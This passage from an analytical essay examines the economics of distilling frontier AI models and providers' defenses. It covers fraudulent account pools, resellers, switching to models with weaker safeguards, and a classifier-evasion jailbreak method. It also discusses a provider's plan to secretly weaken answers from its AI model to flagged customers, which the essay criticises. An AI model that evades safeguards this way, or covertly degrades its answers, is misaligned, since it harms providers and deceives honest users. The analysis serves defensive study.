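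At $0.01 each, all 12,000 tests would cost $120, or about a hundredth of a cent per record if spread over a million later records. Attackers therefore benefit from searching for a reliable method before they scale up, and the provider has to block successful methods quickly.

### Moving to another route

A provider can raise an attacker's costs only up to the cost of his next-best alternative. Suppose two companies' models are equally useful to him. The first bans accounts after 1,000 records, and extraction costs him $15,000. If it starts banning accounts after 50 records, his cost there would rise to $110,000. But if records from the second company cost $0.03 each, he can switch and pay $30,000 in total. The first company then sees the extraction stop, although the attacker's costs have only doubled.

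An attacker whose accounts are banned can keep using the same provider through other accounts, as Alibaba did with Anthropic. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba's distillation campaign, the largest it has measured. The traffic came through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to the second. Anthropic does not say how much traffic it saw before and after the ban, so it is unclear how much the ban disrupted the campaign.

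Zhipu is the clearest case of an attacker moving from one provider to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees gave up on Claude Fable because of its cybersecurity safeguards and moved their extraction to another American laboratory's leading model and to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They used Opus mainly to grade the other model's answers.

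Some attackers prepare for blocks in advance, for example with the automatic switching between access routes mentioned earlier. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say the accused companies spread their work over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any one point. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had used disguised third-party routers to get around its access restrictions.

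Using several providers is weaker evidence of displacement than Zhipu's switch. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models. The agencies say the accused companies want the best capabilities of each model, so they would probably use several even if no provider banned them. Still, a company that already has access to several models can shift its traffic more easily.

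An attacker may also need less data than it collects. In Anthropic's research, distillation significantly improved models with fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested. A response that stopped 99% of Alibaba's traffic would have left about 1.5 million exchanges, more than the one million in the cost model.

### Buying access at a discount

Many attackers reach American models through resellers that Chinese developers call transfer stations, which are servers outside China that forward customers' requests through their own accounts. Qian reports prices as low as 10% of the official rate, and says that a banned operator's suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. He argues that Anthropic and the White House mistake these networks for tools built by a few laboratories, when most customers are ordinary developers, students and researchers. Demand from these users keeps the networks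 in business even when a distiller leaves.

A distiller who buys access through a reseller pays the reseller's price instead of c and a. If that price were a tenth of the hypothetical query price, a million records would cost $1,000, and the reseller's operator would have to replace the banned accounts.

But customers cannot verify which model answered. Qian reports that *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study from the German research centre CISPA, tested 17 such services and found widespread substitution of weaker models. One service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00% on a medical test, compared with 83.82% through Google's official interface.

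If we treat those scores as the share of right answers, a correct answer costs about $0.003 from the reseller and $0.012 from Google without checking. If each check costs $0.02, a correct answer costs about $0.057 from the reseller and $0.036 from Google, because the buyer also pays to check the reseller's many wrong answers. This is a striking example and may not be typical, but it shows that the cost of checking can cancel out a large discount.

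### Bought conversations

An attacker can also buy transcripts that others have already collected. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, included transcripts from data vendors in its distillation pipeline. The vendors had obtained them from routing services and other applications that logged users' conversations with Claude.

The size of this market is uncertain. Qian writes that several Chinese developers described the logs as the transfer stations' real source of profit, but Qian could not verify that operators sell them systematically. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that Qian's account rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Anthropic's later finding about SenseTime supports part of this account, though Anthropic has an interest in the dispute.

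An attacker who buys logs doesn't choose the questions in them. If logs cost $0.02 per exchange and only a quarter of the exchanges suit his purpose, each useful record costs $0.08. He wouldn't buy logs while direct extraction costs $0.015 per useful record, but he would if faster bans raised that cost to $0.11. Bans can therefore increase demand for logs, though they can also reduce the supply if the provider closes the accounts that produce them.

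Some laboratories have their own customers supply the questions. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers for training. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and infers from this that MiniMax wanted the conversations.

The attacker's paying customers can cover the cost of extraction. If they pay $0.02 a request and each account lasts 1,000 records, the attacker makes a $5,000 profit while collecting a million records. If the provider bans each account after 50 records, he loses $90,000 instead. Fast bans can therefore still make this route unprofitable, but customers' payments can cover a moderate increase in costs that the attacker would otherwise have to pay himself.

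### What shared intelligence changes

If providers don't share intelligence, an attacker can use the same payment card or identity document at several of them. Suppose an attacker uses one $5 identity to open accounts with four providers, and each bans it after 50 records. The attacker gets 200 records from that identity, and a million records cost $35,000. If the providers pooled their evidence and banned the identity everywhere after 50 records in total, the cost would return to $110,000.

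Sharing only bans would help less, because the attacker could use all four accounts at once and collect almost 200 records before the first ban. To prevent that, companies have to share signs of suspicious activity while it is happening. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which could work if done quickly enough. According to ASIS International, the White House plans to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate.

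When providers share information, attackers who use the same infrastructure are easier to catch. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so evidence against one campaign could expose others. But an attacker can still move to a provider that doesn't take part, and sharing can't recover conversations already on sale. Tom's Hardware doubts that the agencies' recommendations will stop distillation altogether, even if they make it more costly.

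### Games between the provider and the attacker

Economists and computer scientists have modelled extraction as a game in which each side chooses its best action given what the other does. In *BODAME* (2021), the provider builds a substitute model to answer queries, assuming the attacker will make the best possible copy from its answers. In *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022), Xian, Hong and Ding look for the best attack and defence together and describe an equilibrium between keeping the model private and keeping it useful for honest clients.

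Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, study a provider and a competitor that distils its model. The competitor's expected profit is

R(n) · (1 − d(n)) − S · d(n) − n · p

Here n is the number of tokens the competitor takes, unlike in the cost model above, and p is the price per token. R(n) is the revenue from the resulting model, d(n) is the probability of detection and S is the penalty. A competitor that is caught also has to leave the market. If revenue would be $10 million, the tokens cost $1 million and the chance of detection is 20%, a penalty above $35 million makes distillation unprofitable.

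They prove that a large enough finite penalty deters all distillation. The proof assumes that the risk of detection rises with every token taken, and that a regulator can impose the penalty and remove the competitor from the market. Both assumptions are questionable here. An attacker who spreads queries over new accounts and several providers may keep the risk from rising. Lawfare doubts that the US government's plans will frighten Chinese laboratories, which suggests enforcement would be difficult too.

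Even a finite penalty can be extremely large. In one special case, full deterrence requires a penalty S of at least M · p / d(1), where M is the size of the market, M · p is what the provider would earn if the whole market bought from it, and d(1) is the chance of detecting a single stolen token. If that chance is one in a million, the penalty has to be at least a million times those earnings. The required penalty is lower if the provider tolerates a little distillation. In one example with a steeply rising detection curve, the penalty needed to keep distillation below a fixed level can fall to a quarter of its size if the provider detects distillation after half as many tokens.

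When detection is impossible, Sen and colleagues suggest that the provider make its own smaller, cheaper model from the original and undercut the copy. In their numerical example, 10% of the market buys the original at 0.60 and 60% buys the copy at 0.15. By matching the copy, the provider can take over revenue of 0.09 per potential customer, for a launch cost of 0.01. This reduces the reward for extraction without blocking any queries. But it assumes that the competitor does not cut its price in response, and the provider earns nothing this way against a company that gives its model away.

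Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, model altered text instead of prices. The provider may change its outputs only within a limit, to keep them useful. The attacker may give some of the collected outputs more weight in training, also within a limit. If v(x, y) is the training value of answer y to prompt x, the best responses multiply the probability of that answer by

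e^(−λ · v) for the provider, and e^(η · v) for the attacker

The strengths λ and η depend on the two limits. The provider makes useful answers rarer, and the attacker gives more weight to those he receives. If both use the same measure of value and λ equals η, the two factors cancel and the attacker trains on the original distribution, but with fewer effective examples.

In experiments on mathematics, this adaptive weighting raised the accuracy of student models by roughly 50% relative to ordinary training on the same defended outputs. An attacker can therefore undo some of the damage without sending another query or checking records by hand, but he needs a set of test problems from which his training program can estimate each record's value. The formulas assume fixed limits and a known measure of value, and a provider can't observe either in a real attacker.

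*Let Them Steal* (2026) considers a provider that cannot block or slow queries but can influence what the attacker learns from them. The provider wins if the attacker spends most of his limited query budget on knowledge that does not help him copy the task he wants. If 90% of a million queries are wasted, he has 100,000 useful ones. This result depends on a fixed budget. In the cost model, an attacker who can afford ten times as many queries pays $100,000 instead of $10,000 and still gets a million useful records. He can also switch to another provider, but the games that Sen and Allouah and their colleagues analyse do not include this choice because each has only one provider to copy.

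## Honest clients who are flagged by mistake

Every response that raises an attacker's costs also affects honest clients whom the monitor flags by mistake. When extraction is rare, most flags can be mistakes even if the monitor seldom errs. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are extraction. Its monitor catches 90% of the extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

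| Type of request | Received | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest | 9,999,000 | 9,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,899 |

Only about 8% of the flagged requests are part of an extraction attempt. If the provider refuses them all, it turns away about 11 honest requests for every extraction request it stops.

More generally, if a share π of all requests is extraction, and the monitor catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of flags that are right is

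π · t / (π · t + (1 − π) · f)

With the same monitor, the result depends heavily on how common extraction is:

| Extraction requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |

The number of honest requests flagged is about 10,000 in every row.

Anthropic has published one figure that gives a rough idea of the true share. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the company estimated in its stock-market filing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian report, lists unauthorised resale and use from countries where Claude is unavailable among the violations, so extraction is only part of the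 total. If extraction made up a tenth of that revenue, and revenue were proportional to requests, 0.5 to 0.7% of requests would be extraction and 82 to 86% of the flags raised by the monitor in the example would be correct.

The share of flags that are correct also falls when a defence deters attackers. Anthropic says distillers now extract 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens. If their attempts fell from 1 in 1,000 requests to 1 in 10,000, the share would drop from 47% to 8%, even with the same monitor. A provider that has driven most attackers away should therefore trust its remaining flags less.

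### What Anthropic's error rate counts

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, close to the rate in the example. The Straits Times repeats the figure without saying whether it refers to requests or accounts. The Tribune attributes it to the classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, so it probably refers to requests. KultureGeek also links it to blocked requests, giving it as the filter's error rate and reporting that Anthropic charges for some of those requests. None of the three articles gives an error rate for bans.

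It matters whether a false-positive rate is measured per request or per account, because an account sends many requests. If 0.1% of honest requests trigger the filter, and the errors are independent, a provider that banned accounts at the first flag would ban about 63% of honest customers who send 1,000 requests. If 0.1% were instead the share of honest accounts flagged, it would ban one in 1,000.

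The provider could wait for several flags before acting. At the same error rate, only about 0.4% of customers with 1,000 honest requests would get five or more. But errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a filter that wrongly flags a customer's standard prompt will probably flag it every time the customer sends it. Waiting for five flags also does little against a network that sends only four requests from each account.

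By the same arithmetic, honest customers in the example would pay 92% of any charges for blocked requests. Anthropic was more generous when it released Claude Fable 5 in June, telling customers that they would pay no token costs in most cases where a filter passed their request to a weaker model.

### What a mistake costs the customer

An honest customer who is refused loses one answer and some time. Anthropic's guidance on an earlier model's safety filters advises developers to detect blocked requests, retry them with another model and keep a log to look for mistaken blocks. The company also asks customers to report blocks they think are wrong, which gives it examples for improving the filter.

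A ban does more harm, and an appeal may not help. AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude* says that Anthropic paused its writer's account on the night of 1 October 2026 for "unusual activity" without explaining what was unusual. He had always connected through a Finnish address and paid with his own Uzbek card, and Anthropic sells its services in both countries. He appealed, and less than three days later Anthropic told him that the closure was final. He suspects that he was caught up in the company's measures against Chinese laboratories, though the article doesn't establish this. Because Anthropic told him about the ban, he at least knew that he needed another service.

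A visible switch to a weaker model can disrupt work too. In November 2026, Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, complained that Anthropic had treated his research as an attempt to train a competing model. According to *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026), he used an open model to generate training examples, and Claude only to submit jobs and analyse the results. He says Anthropic moved him from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, ended his sessions and blocked work on fine-tuning. If his account is accurate, he wasn't training on Claude's answers, so this wasn't extraction. Anthropic had not commented, so nobody outside the company can tell what triggered the restrictions.

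Noise and wrong answers harm honest customers in ways that blocking doesn't, because customers go on to use the outputs. An engineer who gets a slightly faulty training script may run it for days and conclude that her idea doesn't work. A researcher measuring the model's abilities may publish scores that are too low, which then mislead other people. Neither knows that the outputs were altered, so they don't complain and the provider doesn't learn of its mistake. Even if the provider later refunded the engineer for the script, she wouldn't recover the time and computing power she spent running it.

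### How an average hides the damage

Most of the studies of classifiers discussed earlier measure harm to honest clients by the defended model's average accuracy, which barely changes when only a few clients are severely harmed. Suppose a classifier with ten categories is normally right 90% of the time. The monitor wrongly flags one honest client in 1,000, and the provider sends that client random answers, which are right 10% of the time. Average accuracy for honest clients falls only from 90% to 89.92%, but the flagged client bears the entire loss and gets a useless service.

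To show this, a study would have to report how many honest clients the monitor flags and how accurate the service is for them. It would also need to include honest clients with broad or unusual needs, such as someone indexing photographs of every kind, because they are most at risk of being flagged by mistake. The typical test user sends pictures much like the training data.

A safety filter that leaves most sessions alone can still block many harmless requests from one group of clients. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that, in Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model. But when seconds0, an anonymous tester, sent Fable 5 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, its safety classifier blocked 43 of them. Both figures can be right, since most sessions probably contain few such questions. Anthropic can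 retune the classifier at any time, so the test result may not hold for later versions. The test also didn't cover extraction monitoring, but an extraction monitor could easily have the same problem with customers who write unusual prompts.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a filter flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. The launch announcement described these filters but left out a fourth restriction, on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed that restriction only in the 319-page system card.

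*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, reproduces the original passage. It gave as examples the systems for a model's first and largest stage of training, the infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and the design of specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective and not inform the user. The passage listed possible methods:

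- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction the user can't see.
- Steering vectors shift the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small set of parameters instead of the whole model.

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it most wanted to stop were also the most willing to break those terms.

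The limits were not aimed at extraction. Someone who asks Fable 5 for help with a training cluster is not copying the model, and the original passage contrasted the hidden limits with the visible response to distillation. WinBuzzer (2026) nevertheless described the limits as safeguards against distillation, and the same confusion probably explains why Techzine reported a concealed intervention against distillers. The case is still relevant because a major provider planned to covertly weaken its answers to paying customers flagged by its detector, and those customers found out about the policy.

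Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. If they sent ten times the average, at least 3% would. Anthropic did not say how many of these requests it expected to flag by mistake.

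Researchers began objecting within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several of their complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the model would become worse at the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

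Howard and Neyshabur objected mainly to the withholding of help, which would also happen under a visible restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected more to the concealment. In Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, however frustrating, and asked why it didn't downgrade requests about AI research in the same way.

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limits visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, describes the change. In the company's apps, the latest Opus model answers flagged requests, and users see which model replied. In the API, which developers use to connect their own software, the service blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer automatically.

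The company therefore stopped concealing the restriction but kept it in place. Lambert welcomed the quick change, which addressed one of his main concerns, but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

Anthropic also reports in the revised card that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. It discusses these failures as a question of the model's welfare and says the version it launched did not increase signs of distress. The failures should also concern customers, because a covert change may do more damage than the provider intended.

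### More mistakes, but visible ones

Anthropic told Fortune to expect the visible limits to flag more honest customers by mistake while it refined the classifier. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the company said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and so flag very few people by mistake. Visible safeguards are easier to bypass, the company said, so the classifier has to flag a wider range of requests.

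One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was soon flagged, apparently by mistake. He had asked Fable 5 to check and correct possible mathematical errors in a published machine-learning paper, and Anthropic switched him to Opus 4.8. He commented that the work was still so good that he wouldn't have noticed the switch if he hadn't been told.

Whether honest customers are better off with open refusals than with secretly weakened answers depends on how much more a hidden mistake harms them than a visible one. If switching to open refusals made false positives ten times as common, honest customers would still gain if a hidden mistake did them more than ten times as much harm. An engineer might need two minutes to read a notice and send the request elsewhere, but four hours to trace a fault in a weakened answer, which is 120 times as long. For a reader who only wanted a quick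 summary, the difference could be close to zero.

### Whether secrecy is justified

The main argument for secrecy is that a visible block gives attackers feedback, as Blacklight's refusals did. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute for getting prompts past Anthropic's classifiers. The method repeatedly changes a prompt, using the classifier's reaction to choose the next version. A slightly worse answer is much harder for an attacker to interpret than a block.

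But the essay also points out that Anthropic used visible blocks for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. If secrecy were clearly the stronger defence, Anthropic would probably have used it there too.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how long the weakened answers would go undetected. One thought Chinese developers would learn to recognise them within hours and treat them as refusals. Another doubted this, because a developer who had never seen the model's full-strength work on AI research would have nothing to compare the answers with.

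Attackers can often detect covertly degraded or misleading outputs more easily than honest customers, because they can check answers against known ones or compare replies from several accounts. An honest customer usually has one account and no reason to suspect anything, so these outputs may deceive honest customers for longer than they deceive attackers.

The opposing argument is that a provider owes a paying customer either a proper answer or a refusal. A customer who is refused can ask a competitor, but one who gets a covertly weakened answer has paid for something other than what the provider advertised. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of the Opus models. Under the original policy, Fable itself would have written the weakened answers, so customers would presumably have paid full price for them.

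This argument applies to honest clients who are flagged, but it is much weaker for actual distillers, who opened fraudulent accounts to get the answers. The provider can't tell the two groups apart. If 92% of the flagged requests are honest, as in the example, a covert response mostly deceives people who have done nothing wrong. The case for deception is considerably stronger if only 1% are honest.

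Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted in the essay, prohibit using its services to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The essay calls this absurdly broad because it could cover almost any AI research. If the terms are read that broadly, someone like Shao could break them without extracting anything, and Anthropic might not consider restricting that person a mistake.

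The clause limits what customers may do. It doesn't authorize Anthropic to respond to a violation with deliberately worse answers, and it doesn't justify giving them to a customer who has complied. Nor does it settle whether knowingly selling such answers is lawful. The critics Goldman quotes based their objections on trust, competition and scientific progress, not on a particular law. The same legal question would arise whenever a provider followed US agencies' advice to alter suspected distillers' responses and the suspect was an honest customer.

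### Disclosure, review and appeal

A provider can announce that it sometimes weakens answers without telling the affected clients. Anthropic did this in its original policy for Fable 5, though it put the announcement deep in a long document. As a result, customers far outside the 0.03% began to doubt their answers. The essay reports that the author's friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the limits and were extremely hesitant to use the model. A more prominent announcement would have been fairer but would also have spread those doubts to more people.

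Outside checks could reduce the doubts. The essay ends with a text about the policy, generated by Fable 5, that proposes independent audits of what the hidden limits target and notices for verified legitimate users. An auditor could detect if the limits gradually widened, which customers could not. The notices would protect well-known research groups better than a student working alone, and an attacker who passed the verification would also receive them.

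A second check before the provider responds to a flag would reduce mistakes. Anthropic points out that the first classifier in its two-stage filters can raise more false alarms because it doesn't block requests itself. If the first classifier wrongly flags 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly blocks 2% of those, the system blocks 0.1% of honest requests.

People could review the remaining flags one at a time, but at five minutes each, the 10,899 flags in the example would take about 900 hours. If the reviewers confirmed 95% of the real extraction requests and cleared 90% of the honest ones, about 1,000 honest requests would remain flagged, compared with 855 extraction requests. Reviewers would probably do better with whole accounts or networks, where they can see payment details and timing.

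If customers can see that they have been flagged, they can appeal, which can correct some of the remaining errors, especially if they know the reason. The banned AppleInsider.ru writer could only describe his situation and hope that he had answered the right accusation. When the API blocks a Fable 5 request, it returns a reason, which gives a developer more information for an appeal but also gives an attacker a hint.

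Finally, a provider could reserve covert responses for cases where it is almost certain that a request is extraction. Suppose it wants to be right about 99% of the requests it covertly alters. If 1 in 10,000 requests is extraction and the monitor still catches 90% of extraction requests, the monitor can wrongly flag at most about one in 1.1 million honest requests. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor is that accurate, the provider would have to test it on about 3.3 million requests known to be honest and get no false alarms.

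A provider could be more certain with evidence about a whole network than with a score for one request. But even a provider that is certain someone is using a reseller's network for distillation can be wrong about many of the reseller's other customers. These customers may have broken the rules by buying access there, but they aren't copying the model. They would also get wrong answers if the provider falsified every answer sent through the network.
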